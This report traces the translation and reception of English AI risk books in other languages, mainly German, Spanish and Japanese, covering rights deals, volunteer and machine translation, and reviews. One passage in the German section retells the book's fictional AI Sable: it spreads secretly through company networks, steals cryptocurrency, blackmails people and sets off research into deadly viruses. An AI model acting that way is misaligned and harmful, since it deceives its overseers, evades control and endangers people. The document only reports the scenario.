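# Translation and Reception of English-Language AI Risk Writings in Other Languages

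## Which writings are meant, and how does a text reach another language?

AI risk writing consists of books, essays and forum posts whose authors argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or wipe out humanity. Most of the best-known examples appeared first in English, between 2005 and 2025. Some were translated within a year or two, others took much longer, and many were never translated. A lot depended on the form of the text, because a publisher can sell translation rights to a book, while a blog post usually needs a reader abroad who is willing to translate it in their spare time.

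### The vocabulary

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass humans and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good outlined how this could happen. A machine able to improve itself would build a better one, which would then build an even better one more quickly. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" with a 1993 essay.

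Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines its opposite, misalignment, as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. The report leaves open whose intentions count, since a developer, a user and a society may want different things. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, so a disaster that leaves survivors is still existential if they can never recover.

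The people and money behind translations of web texts came largely from two overlapping groups, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. EA is a movement that tries to find and do what does the most good, and a large funder of AI safety work. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. The rationalist community is the network of readers and groups that grew around the forum LessWrong and the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

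### Seven books and a great deal of web writing

In the oldest of the books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with them by 2045. He looked forward to this, so the book is hardly a warning, but it matters here because it brought the word "singularity" to a wide public.

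*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, influenced later writing on AI risk. Bostrom observes that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that our fate could likewise come to depend on machines more intelligent than we are, though we have the advantage of making the first move. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a range of futures with advanced AI, some pleasant and some fatal. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore keep deferring to them.

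Two more books came out in 2020. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics and rates it the largest existential risk of the coming century. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is more journalistic and follows researchers as they discover how learning systems pick up the wrong lesson from data or rewards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and is the bluntest of the seven. It argues that sufficiently smart AIs would develop goals that conflict with ours and would easily win the conflict. Each chapter ends with a QR code that links to further material online, and these codes later caused problems for translators.

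The web writing is far larger and much less organized. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, blog essays on reasoning and AI that later became the collection *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The forum LessWrong opened in 2009, and the EA Forum has since played a similar role for the effective altruism community. Yudkowsky also wrote the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which led some of its readers to LessWrong.

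Around 2020, newcomers to AI safety were advised to read everything on a forum devoted to alignment or find a researcher willing to talk. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course named after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), gave them a syllabus instead. It began as preparation for a reading group in Cambridge whose new members kept dropping out because they could not follow the discussion. During the pandemic the organisers moved it online, and 230 people from across the world applied to the second round. BlueDot Impact, the company that runs the course, reported in *Course portfolio vision* that it had trained about 5,000 people across all its subjects. The syllabus links to many other texts, so translating the course means translating those texts too.

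### When a publisher buys the rights

A book normally reaches another language through a contract between two publishers. The publisher of the English original usually holds the translation rights, though some authors keep them and have an agent sell them. Fordham University Press describes the process in Ask UP's *How does translation licensing work?*, a page of answers from university presses. The foreign publisher asks for the manuscript and reviews, reads them, and makes an offer that states the term of the licence, a timetable and usually an advance against royalties. If the rights holder accepts, the foreign publisher commissions a translator.

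NYU Press says on the same page that it does not license books to translators who have no publishing house to produce and sell the translation. Springer Nature has the same rule, according to its guidelines in *Rights, Permissions, Third Party Distribution*. Those guidelines say that a foreign publisher may take up to three months to consider a title and that securing a contract can take at least six months. The publisher then usually has up to two years to bring the book to market. A translation lag (the time between the first English publication and the foreign one) of about two years can therefore be explained without politics or lack of interest. Both accounts come from academic publishing, and a trade publisher may well move faster with a bestseller.

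Foreign publishers choose which books to translate, and they choose on commercial grounds. Springer Nature advises authors who want their books translated to avoid niche subjects and use international examples, and warns that foreign publishers do not consider British or American examples international. A book about human extinction fits the advice about international examples better than most.

The foreign publisher also oversees the translation. Under most agreements, the original publisher may review it and will pass that right on to an author who reads the language well enough, but for a Korean or Japanese edition of an American book there is often no such author. The foreign publisher has the sales staff, the access to bookshops and the incentive to distribute the book better than any volunteer could.

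The contract covers only the book. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also planned an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of between 150,000 and 300,000 words. Foreign publishers would not print QR codes leading to a website in English, so MIRI sought its own translators and second readers in eight languages and offered to pay them. It warned that some languages might have to go without a translated supplement.

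### When volunteers translate

Web texts have no rights department to arrange translations, so the choice of text depends on the taste and stamina of whoever likes an essay enough to translate it. LessWrong's *Translations Into Other Languages*, a list that users last edited in February 2023, shows that these efforts usually stayed small. The French project page has two essays, and the Spanish one has 15, most of them translated by a single user. Russian and Hebrew readers, however, each had a complete translation of HPMOR.

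A Portuguese-language team lasted much longer, and its account, *Translations the Portuguese experience*, is a good description of successful translation work. From 2015 the volunteers translated and published almost 400 posts, about as much text as six 200-page books. They preferred introductions that take six to twelve minutes to read. They reasoned that anyone resembling the typical effective altruist already reads English fluently, so it was worth translating for everyone else. They assigned texts by each volunteer's interests and kept a glossary so that everyone translated new terms the same way. One of the editors revised every translation. The team shared each post in Facebook groups and a quarterly newsletter. By 2022 it had shrunk from seven translators to two.

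For years the team translated texts without asking permission. When they looked into it, they found that authors and organisations often refused or did not answer in time, and that the news site Vox did not allow individuals to translate its articles. The team then had to choose between translating illegally and not translating at all.

Volunteer translations also go out of date. *Translations of our content*, a page by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Portuguese, German and other translations of its article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, and warns that some translations may not match the updated originals. Publishers have a reason to update a translation because they can sell the revised edition, whereas a volunteer who finished one in 2023 has usually moved on to other things.

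### When a funder pays

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, tried to fund this work in 2022. Its call, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, uses the example of Nate Soares's essay *On Caring*, which took him some hours to write and kept gaining readers afterwards. Someone who translates it into French achieves some fraction of that effect with less effort than the writing took. The translator can also use hindsight to pick the one piece in ten or a hundred that turned out best.

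The funder largely chooses the texts under this arrangement. The call listed priorities, including the Sequences and AGI Safety Fundamentals, and successful applicants could expect suggestions for specific pieces. It left out books because they require a publisher's cooperation. Applicants might have to pass a paid test. They could then translate the texts themselves or, as the funder preferred, hire several professionals for small trial tasks, keep the good ones and review their work.

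That leaves the grantee to do most of the quality checking, which is harder than it looks. A member of a team translating into Russian commented under the call that most people do not notice when a fluent translation differs quite a lot in meaning from the original.

Distribution was the weak point. According to the call, translated work will not find readers automatically. *Translating EA online content*, written in 2022 by the organiser of a German project, describes three months of work on longtermist texts at about ten hours a week. Proofreading took the most time, and none of the texts was online when the organiser wrote. Open Philanthropy stopped funding part-time individuals in November 2023, after about 40 grants totalling some $950,000, and asked instead for full-time teams that would hire and vet translators and check their work. Tlön, an organisation directed by Pablo Stafforini,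 is devoted to translating texts on effective altruism and existential risk into several languages.

### When a machine translates

In an early LessWrong thread, *Less Wrong in Other Languages*, one user expected automatic translation to be "pretty worthless" for this material and wanted people who understood the essays to translate them. That view was fair then but is now badly out of date. In the experiment described in *Translating everything with LLMs*, one person used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, to translate a long essay on AI policy into 17 languages for about $45. The experimenter spoke one of those languages fluently and could more or less read another.

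Anyone can choose a text on those terms, but the work is no longer cheap once someone has to check 17 translations. Here another model criticised the output, and friends looked over a few languages. The Polish reader found the translation quite readable, the French reader called it OK but soulless, and the Greek reader thought it accurate but unlike anything a Greek would write. Some chapters broke off partway because the experimenter had set the output limit too low, an error anyone who could read the language would notice. Stronger models have appeared since, so these complaints about style may not hold for long. The results went onto GitHub, a code-sharing site where few general readers will come across them.

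MIRI turned down volunteers who offered only machine translations of its supplement. It did not want to send thousands of people to hundreds of pages without being able to verify that it endorsed the content.

Readers can also machine-translate a text themselves. *In favor of an AI-powered translation button on the EA Forum* (Pham, 2024) proposed letting visitors translate any post with a click, and a reply pointed out that Chrome already does this. The reader then chooses the text, nobody checks the translation, and nothing has to be distributed. The process leaves no edition, download count or translator's name for later researchers to find. English texts therefore probably have more readers in other languages than the list of translations suggests, but nobody knows how many more.

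### What counts as evidence of reception

Reception is how readers responded to a text, whether by buying, reviewing, citing or replying to it, forming groups, or taking up careers. None of these responses is easy to measure.

Reviews are the easiest to find, but each records the response of one reader, whom an editor picked and who may have read the book in English. Press coverage in China is also hard to interpret, because a mild article may reflect either a mild opinion or a journalist's caution. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of how Chinese media handled a widely read American scenario of an AI race, acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether censorship comes from the writer, the editor or the state.

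Print runs are weaker evidence of readership than they seem, because publishers set them by forecasting demand before the public has seen the book. Sales would be better evidence, but publishers seldom release them, and a sold copy may sit unread. Web statistics are also limited, since a view may come from someone who read to the end or someone who closed the tab. The Portuguese site drew about 25,000 views a year from a potential readership of some 274 million, and its older posts, some of them outdated or amateurish, could draw more than ten times as many views as new ones.

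Surveys measure influence more directly, because respondents report what influenced them. But they reach the people who stayed involved and miss those who read a translated essay, found it absurd and went back to work. Claims about careers have the same problem, even where organisations have the means to collect better evidence. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist audited 17 programmes that train people for the field. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

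Anecdotes are the weakest evidence, but often the only evidence available. A researcher who credits a translated book with a career change is probably sincere, but cannot know what would have happened without it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran AI Safety Fundamentals, made the same point about the course, saying that people take it because they are already interested in the subject, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused.

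A commenter on Open Philanthropy's call suggested delaying funding for a few randomly chosen languages by a year or two and comparing the results. The funder declined, saying that the drawbacks of waiting were too great and that there were too few languages, with too many other differences between them, for the comparison to give a clear answer.

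## Which books were translated, when and by whom?

Translated editions are easier to trace than their readers, because a copyright page normally names the publisher, the translator and the year. The table covers the seven books from the previous section and *Our Final Invention* (2013), a warning about AI by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Editions marked "not checked" may well exist.

| Language | *Superintelligence* (2014) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Kurzweil, Barrat, Tegmark, Russell, Ord, Christian |
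|---|---|---|---|
| German | Suhrkamp, 2014; translator Jan-Erik Strasser | Droemer, by September 2026; translator not found | not checked |
| Simplified Chinese | not checked | planned in 2025; publication not confirmed | not checked |
| Japanese | Nikkei, November 2017; translator not found | not confirmed | not checked |
| Russian | not checked | planned in 2025; publication not confirmed | not checked |
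| Spanish | Teell, October 2016; translator not found | Destino, April 2026; translator not found | not checked |
| French | not checked | not yet planned in 2025; not confirmed | not checked |
| Korean | not checked | planned in 2025; publication not confirmed | not checked |

### *Superintelligence* in German, Spanish and Japanese

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in hardback on 3 July 2014. Suhrkamp in Berlin published the German edition, *Superintelligenz* (Bostrom, 2014), before the end of the year, under licence from Oxford and in a translation by Jan-Erik Strasser. The book runs to almost 480 pages, about 70 of them endnotes. Translating, editing and printing it could hardly have taken less than six months, so Suhrkamp presumably bought the rights before the English edition came out and had Strasser work from the manuscript.

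The date of the Spanish translation is less certain. BookWyrm, a user-edited catalogue, lists the paperback of *Superinteligencia* (Bostrom, 2016) as published by Teell on 4 October 2016. A Central American university catalogue lists *Superinteligencia* (Bostrom, 2014) as a third edition published in Oxford, with a copyright date of 2014. But the ISBN in that entry starts with 978-84, the prefix for Spain, so the cataloguer probably took the place and year from the notice about the English original. October 2016 is therefore more likely, though a publisher's own page would be more reliable than either catalogue.

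The Japanese edition, *スーパーインテリジェンス* (Bostrom, 2017), was the last of the three to appear. The National Diet Library dates it to November 2017. The book arm of the business newspaper Nikkei published it, announcing in the blurb that the Japanese edition had arrived "at last". The main title is the English word in Japanese script, and the subtitle means roughly "transcendent AI and the fate of humanity". The volume has 717 pages, more than twice as many as the Spanish one.

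Subtracting the English publication date gives these translation lags:

| Language | *Superintelligence* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2014 − 3 July 2014 = under 6 months | about September 2026 − 16 September 2025 = about 12 months |
| Spanish | 4 October 2016 − 3 July 2014 = 27 months | 24 April 2026 − 16 September 2025 = 7 months |
| Japanese | November 2017 − July 2014 = 40 months | no confirmed edition |

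The periods in Springer Nature's guidelines add up to about 30 months for an academic title. The German edition came out remarkably fast, and the Spanish one came out within the 30 months. The Japanese edition took ten months longer than that, perhaps because Nikkei bought the rights late or because the translation took so long.

### The foreign editions of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Sales of rights to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book began well before publication. According to The Bookseller, a British trade magazine, the agent Max Brockman sold the United Kingdom and Commonwealth rights to The Bodley Head, which planned to publish on 18 September 2025, at the same time as the American publisher. The book's website gives 16 September for the American edition, and the lags above start from that date.

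Translators were also at work before the English edition appeared. MIRI sought help with its online supplement in eight languages: Italian, European Spanish, Dutch, Korean, Mandarin in simplified characters, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. It wanted a supplement in every language the book would appear in, so the list is a fair guide to the editions then planned.

French was missing, and MIRI confirmed that no French edition was planned yet. It expected more languages to follow, since publishers in some markets prefer to see how the English edition does before committing. German and Japanese were also missing, perhaps because no publisher had bought the rights or because MIRI already had the translators it needed.

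The Spanish edition is the best documented. Destino, an imprint of the Planeta group, scheduled *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* ("If anyone creates it, we will all die"; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2026) for publication on 24 April 2026. Destino's press sheet does not name the translator.

Apple's bookshop lists a Dutch edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Als iemand dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood*, dated 2026. When MIRI asked for Dutch translators, one reader wondered why it bothered, since practically every well-educated Dutch person reads English very well. Another replied that many of them can read English but find a whole book in it a chore. MIRI said Dutch and Bulgarian would likely be lower priorities if it had to drop languages from the book's supplement. The Dutch publisher made the decision about the book itself.

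The evidence for a German edition is Vera Linß's review for the Catholic news agency KNA, *Maschine gegen Mensch* (Linß, 2026), dated 28 September 2026. The agency credited the cover image to Droemer. Linß describes the book as new but refers to it by its English title and gives neither a publication date nor a translator. The lag of about 12 months is therefore an estimate, and the true lag is shorter if Droemer published the book some months before the review.

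Spanish readers waited 20 months less for the 2025 book than for Bostrom's. German readers probably waited longer for it than for Bostrom's, although a year is still quick by publishing standards. The gap between the German and Spanish editions also shrank. The German *Superintelligenz* appeared at least 21 months before the Spanish edition, whereas the Spanish edition of the 2025 book came out first in 2026, by about five months at most.

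Two books and two languages are too few to show a trend, and the books differ greatly. Bostrom wrote for an academic press and imagined his reader as a younger version of himself, which he admitted might narrow the audience considerably. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a short polemic for a general audience, and their agent was selling it abroad before publication. By 2025, language models could also speed up translation. MIRI accepted that some professional translators of its supplement would use them, as long as skilled people checked the text against the original. Whether the book's translators used them is unknown. The simplest explanation for the shorter Spanish lag is that a big trade publisher bought a heavily promoted book early.

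In late 2026, it was less clear whether editions had come out in the other languages. Chinese, Korean and Russian editions were planned in 2025, but that is weak evidence that they went on sale. There is no confirmed plan for a Japanese or French edition.

These gaps matter more for this book than for most. Yudkowsky told The Bookseller that the book would be a success if an international treaty shut down further escalation of AI capabilities. Linß reports that the authors want the most important powers to act together, and names the United States, Britain, China and Russia as examples. Dutch and Spanish editions do little to persuade anyone in China or Russia. Officials there can read the English original or have it summarised, but a lasting treaty would also need some support from people who do neither.

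### Literary, business and general publishers

Suhrkamp also publishes Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas, so *Superintelligenz* appeared in German as a work of philosophy. The publisher kept the endnotes, bibliography and index, and in 2016 added a special academic edition, which reached its fourth printing in 2020. It also published *Die Zukunft der Menschheit*, a collection of six Bostrom essays, again in Strasser's translation, so readers could explore the wider philosophy behind *Superintelligenz* in German. One essay argues that preventing existential risks should be a global priority, and three concern human enhancement and becoming posthuman.

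Suhrkamp's cover text is less cautious than Bostrom's foreword. It describes the book's message as eminently political and urges readers to act together "now", before the genie is out of the bottle. In the foreword, Bostrom writes that the book does not argue that a breakthrough in AI is close, and that many of its arguments are probably wrong.

Nikkei's book arm is well suited to titles about management, finance and technology, so a Japanese reader was more likely to find Bostrom's book among books on what AI would do to companies than among works of moral philosophy. The library also classifies it under artificial intelligence rather than philosophy. In Spain the publisher was Teell, a much smaller house than Suhrkamp or Nikkei, with less power to get a demanding book reviewed and displayed. The Spanish edition kept the bibliography and index, and at least one university library in Central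 America acquired it.

The 2025 book has two confirmed publishers in the table's languages, and both aim at a wider public. Droemer is a general trade publisher of popular fiction and non-fiction. Destino is best known for novels, and the press contacts on its press sheet are the staff who handle international fiction and Spanish-language narrative and essays.

Destino also adapted the sales pitch. The American website relied on names such as the actor Stephen Fry and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The Spanish sheet quotes a technology journalist, a philosopher and Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch AI. Sevilla says the authors are wrong to predict human extinction but right about the challenge. The sheet's summary ends more mildly than the book, with a call to act now so that AI becomes "una aliada, no una amenaza" (an ally, not a threat).

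## How were the books received in German?

The clearest record of how Germans read Bostrom comes from philosophers. Suhrkamp's name probably helped, since philosophers tend to notice its books. No review of *Superintelligenz* in a national newspaper or on the radio has come to light, although the cover text described the book as a fascinating journey through oracles, supercomputers and brain simulations, which seemed likely to interest arts editors.

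Some of the philosophers worked from the English original. Thorn, of the philosophy department in Düsseldorf, reviewed the Oxford edition in English in *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*. Thorn called the book "systematic and scholarly" and fairly comprehensive, but endorsed it conditionally, describing its subject as a very important field of study if Bostrom's arguments are correct.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an English-language seminar paper from Karlsruhe that probably dates from 2017, reduces the book to one thesis and the claims that support it. The thesis is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility. One supporting claim is that an early superintelligence could take control of any resource on earth, including people. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that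 a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a very intelligent machine may not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with quite different final goals would still have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This layout helps readers who reject the conclusion see which claim to dispute.

### Rosengrün on Bostrom's ethics

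The most detailed German critique is of *Die Zukunft der Menschheit*, a collection of six Bostrom essays that Suhrkamp published in 2018, after *Superintelligenz*. The essays first appeared in English between 2003 and 2013. Sebastian Rosengrün, who teaches at CODE, a Berlin university, reviewed the collection for a German online philosophy journal in *Bostrom, Nick* (2020). He warns that anyone who knows *Superintelligenz* and hopes for more about AI will probably be disappointed. He calls the collection a good introduction to Bostrom's work in German, but finds nothing in it that English-speaking philosophers had not already been discussing for years.

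Rosengrün agrees with much of the book. Rosengrün praises the conceptual work in the opening essay, which sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, a plateau, repeated collapse and recovery, and a posthuman condition. Rosengrün also finds it hard to deny that technology is the main force behind human development, and agrees that scholars have neglected human extinction, which Bostrom had complained gets less attention than dung beetles and *Star Trek*.

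Rosengrün objects mostly to the ethics. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "ok" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. This reminds Rosengrün of Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who argued in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. But Jonas's command is categorical, whereas Bostrom's rule depends on probabilities, and Rosengrün sees in it a "naive utilitarianism" that tries to put a number on every moral question. It is also doubtful whether Bostrom's preferred future would contain "genuine human life" at all. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it meets any of several criteria, such as an extremely long life expectancy, a population above a trillion or the absence of mental suffering. Rosengrün finds this definition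 surprisingly vague for a leading posthumanist.

Rosengrün is angriest at Bostrom's claim that the life of someone who dies at 15 of an agonising illness, after years of poverty and isolation, is generally worse and worth less than a happy life of 80 years. Rosengrün calls such comparisons a perversion. Bostrom distinguishes the value of a life, meaning how well it goes for the person living it, from that person's moral status, which can be equal in both cases. Rosengrün acknowledges the distinction but says it does not help. German readers may hear in "weniger wert" (worth less) an echo of the Nazi phrase for lives the regime considered unworthy of living, though the review does not mention this.

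Rosengrün also disputes the idea that people could simply choose whether to become posthuman. A philosopher of technology can in theory refuse to use the internet, but could hardly do the job without it. A philosopher who turned down cognitive enhancement would be in the same position once students began to prefer cleverer lecturers. Rosengrün finds Bostrom's case for posthuman dignity circular, because Bostrom picks a concept of dignity broad enough to cover posthumans and then concludes that they have it.

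Some of the damage came from the translation. One German sentence reads as if we were saved from the atomic bomb only because, luckily, building one takes a rare and expensive ingredient. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, this sounds monstrously cynical. In the English original, Bostrom wrote that the discovery of the bomb could have led to the end of civilisation if anyone had been able to build one from common materials. Rosengrün had to check the original to find this out, which most readers of a translation don't do.

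Suhrkamp's reputation worked against the book here. The volume has no bibliography, no index and no explanation of the order of the essays, which Rosengrün considers unworthy of an academic publisher. A trade publisher would probably have escaped that complaint. Rosengrün still recommends the essays, writing that one simply has to have read Bostrom, however much some of the arguments drive one to despair. The imprint got Bostrom a serious reading in a philosophy journal, though the nine-page review was mostly critical.

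Judging by the Karlsruhe outline, very little of this criticism applies to *Superintelligenz*. None of the supporting claims in the outline depends on utilitarianism or on posthumans being desirable. Someone who follows Jonas and finds Bostrom's calculations obscene could still fear a machine that takes control of the earth's resources, and would have a categorical reason not to build it. The criticism applies more strongly to longtermism, which needs some account of how much weight the future should get against the present.

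### Longtermism in the German press, 2022

According to the organiser of the German translation project mentioned earlier, anyone who searched the German web for "Longtermism" in 2022 found two articles in major newspapers, both of which portrayed the idea as far from reality and potentially dangerous. Nobody in effective altruism (EA) had put an explanation online in German. The organiser was a supporter who wanted better coverage and may have been irritated by the articles. The organiser also said that German speakers formed the largest EA community outside the English-speaking world, and that they had some German material on effective giving but none on longtermism. This gap is plausible because people active in the community could read the English texts and had little need of German ones, although the journalists were writing for a wider public.

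The organiser hoped that translations would give journalists and academics a reliable text to consult, let people browsing in German come across the ideas by chance, and give local groups something to hand to newcomers. The organiser was most confident about the effect on public perception and thought the other benefits needed more evidence. The organiser also admitted that even a good introduction would not guarantee favourable coverage. Rosengrün's review supports that caution, because Rosengrün had compared the German with the English and still objected.

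The project began with an introduction to longtermism, followed by articles on the main risks to humanity's future and a text on why readers should think harder about their careers. Most of the risk articles were from 80,000 Hours, whose articles the organiser considered the most thorough. The project also included some basic texts on effective altruism and several essays from *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series arguing that AI could make this century the most important in human history.

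At the end of the project, some of the Karnofsky essays still needed proofreading, and the organiser was looking for a proofreader. The article on catastrophic biological risks had taken especially long. Its translator had no background in the life sciences, and the organiser had to revise most of the text heavily. In a small test, a translator working with AI produced a much better text than a machine alone. That was a reasonable finding in 2022, but it is weak evidence about current models. Nothing was online yet, so the project could not show whether a German explanation would have changed what the newspapers wrote.

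Its most useful result was that the organiser came to think Germans should write their own introductions to effective altruism. An original text can use familiar examples and build on ideas its readers already hold, whereas a translation easily seems foreign and meets opposition for that reason. Translations also carry over the framing of the English texts, which may displace perspectives that Germans would have developed themselves. Scientific articles were an exception, because topics such as biology or nuclear risk need less cultural adaptation.

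A German text on the long-term future could have opened with Jonas's duty to preserve genuine human life, which had been in print in German since 1979, and left the arithmetic of future populations until later. That might have reduced some of the hostility towards longtermism, but it would also have changed the argument, since Jonas does not ask anyone to maximise anything.

The project was also a trial run for a proposed service that would translate texts on effective altruism into many languages. The organiser's proposal was among the winners of an ideas competition held by the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After three months of practical experience, the organiser was less keen on a central organisation, because most of the work is best done by people who know the local context. They can hold a competition for a German word for longtermism, as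 the organiser did, and answer journalists' calls. The organiser warned against attracting media attention before anyone was ready to deal with it.

### Mühlhoff's bestseller

By 2025 the critics had a popular book of their own. That July, Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, published *KI und der neue Faschismus* for eight euros with Reclam, a publisher best known for cheap paperback classics. On his own page about the book, *AI and the New Fascism*, Mühlhoff (2025) reports that by 10 November 2026 it had spent 50 of the roughly 69 weeks since publication on *Der Spiegel*'s list of bestselling non-fiction paperbacks. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, gave it its Political Book prize for 2026. No comparable sales-list figure is available for any of the AI risk books translated into German.

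The publisher's announcement outlines the argument, which starts with Elon Musk and Donald Trump dismissing large numbers of public employees to build an "AI state". Meanwhile, technology executives present AI as the answer to humanity's biggest problems, although their industry depends on exploitation and contempt for human dignity. Mühlhoff then asks why speculation about "salvation or annihilation through AI" distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing, and how to recognise the increasingly fascist tendencies in the alliance between the industry and the new right. In his review for the Austrian weekly *Falter*, Matthias Dusini wrote that the book dismantles the rhetoric of the "AI prophets" and exposes their questionable ideology.

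Rosengrün disputes Bostrom's premises, while Mühlhoff objects to how talk of extinction affects public debate, regardless of who turns out to be right about the machines. Mühlhoff argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers are on the same side, because both keep people looking at a hypothetical future while companies and governments gain power in the present.

The argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms assumes that attention is scarce, so that time spent on extinction is lost to issues such as surveillance and working conditions. This may be true of a parliamentary committee with a full timetable. It is less clearly true of the reading public, since Mühlhoff's book about the present harms of AI sold very well in Germany while warnings of extinction were widespread. The warnings may even have led readers to it.

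The argument also fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because the treaty they want would hurt the companies that Mühlhoff attacks. A critic has a good reply, which is that enforcing the treaty would give more control over computing to governments, including the American one that Mühlhoff accuses of building an AI state. People who fear extinction have to explain why this is the smaller danger. They can answer that a bad government can eventually fall while extinction is permanent, but this will persuade only readers who already think extinction reasonably likely.

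Agone published a French edition of the German critique in September 2026 and Pluto Press published an English one in November, 14 and 16 months after the original. A Turkish edition is due in 2027. French readers can therefore buy a German attack on speculation about annihilation, but no French edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has been confirmed yet.

### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2026

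Few Germans worried about AI when *Superintelligenz* came out, but by the time Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, the subject was already being debated. *Düstere Warnungen* (2026) ("Gloomy Warnings"), on the science pages of the regional daily Stuttgarter Zeitung, quoted an expert in its standfirst who said that humans could stand in the way of an AI and its goals. The newspaper's politics section was less receptive. The headline of *Risiko Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) accused the "AI gurus" of having a God complex, and the standfirst described a debate that had got out of hand. Neither headline mentions the book, but together they show what sort of reception it was likely to get.

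Droemer's German blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes it as a wake-up call, asks whether humanity is facing its end, and calls the demand for an immediate halt radical. It recommends the book to readers of Bostrom and Tegmark, so the publisher evidently thought both had German readers it could attract. This is only indirect evidence of Tegmark's reception, and it doesn't show what German reviewers thought of *Life 3.0* or Russell's *Human Compatible*.

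Linß's review for KNA was fairly sympathetic. It concedes that many people will take the prediction of extinction for alarmism, but says the authors can explain their fear quite plausibly. Linß notes that they do not claim to know when an AI would turn against people, or exactly how. Instead, they tell a story about an invented model called Sable, which secretly develops its own peculiarities and spreads through company networks after its release. It steals cryptocurrency and blackmails people to pay for more chips, and eventually sets off research that produces deadly viruses. Linß found it oppressive how much of this resembles reality.

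The comparison was topical because, as the review points out, there were more and more reports in the autumn of 2026 of AI agents doing things nobody had trained them to do, while the companies maintained that they had the problem under control. A reviewer in 2014 had no such reports to compare with Bostrom's scenarios. A vivid story is still weak evidence for a forecast, because readers tend to find a detailed sequence of events more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. The forecast has to rest on the general argument, which Linß summarises fairly: an AI trained for top performance will always try to exhaust its resources, including beyond what people intended.

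Linß also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares go further than many other researchers, who tend to imagine human deaths as collateral damage, if at all. In their book, the AI has a reason to act against people directly, because people would try to restrict it and might build competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares need only assume that the machine develops intentions, whether or not it is conscious. They therefore avoid a dispute Rosengrün had with Bostrom, whose essay on whether we live in a computer simulation relies on a computer being conscious if it runs the right program.

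The review's standfirst softens the book by saying that the authors supply arguments for more regulation, whereas Droemer's blurb says that the book explains why conventional regulation must fail. Because Germany already has the EU's AI Act, a reader who takes the book as a case for more regulation may conclude that Europe is on the right track, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a halt would be enough. Further down, Linß reports their demand accurately and compares the proposed agreement to nuclear arms control. Linß concludes that the agreement hardly looks politically feasible at the moment, but that the book provides important arguments for tackling it soon.

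No hostile German review of the book itself has come to light, so one agency review does not show how German reviewers in general received it. KNA was also not committed to one side of the debate. According to Mühlhoff's page, KNA's reviewer Jana Ballweber called him one of the most interesting thinkers in German philosophy of technology.

Linß addresses the suspicion that commercial motives lie behind the warnings. The review says there is much to suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly pursuing their own business interests in the current debate, but that the alignment problem remains unsolved and gets worse as the systems become more capable. This is probably the best short answer to the distraction argument. A company can profit from talking about a real danger, so Mühlhoff's readers would still need a reason to think this danger isn't real.

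## How did Japanese readers take the singularity and superintelligence?

Kurzweil was available in Japanese about ten years before Bostrom, so many Japanese readers first learned of superintelligence from an optimist. NHK Publishing issued *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007 as *ポスト・ヒューマン誕生* ("The Birth of the Posthuman"), without the word "singularity" in the title. By 2016 the word was famous enough to sell a book, and the publisher released a shortened version as *シンギュラリティは近い* ("The Singularity Is Near").

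### The "2045 problem"

Takuya Matsuda, a retired astrophysicist from Kobe University, probably did more than anyone to popularise the idea. In January 2013 Matsuda published *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), a small 223-page paperback subtitled "the day computers surpass humanity" (Matsuda, 2013).

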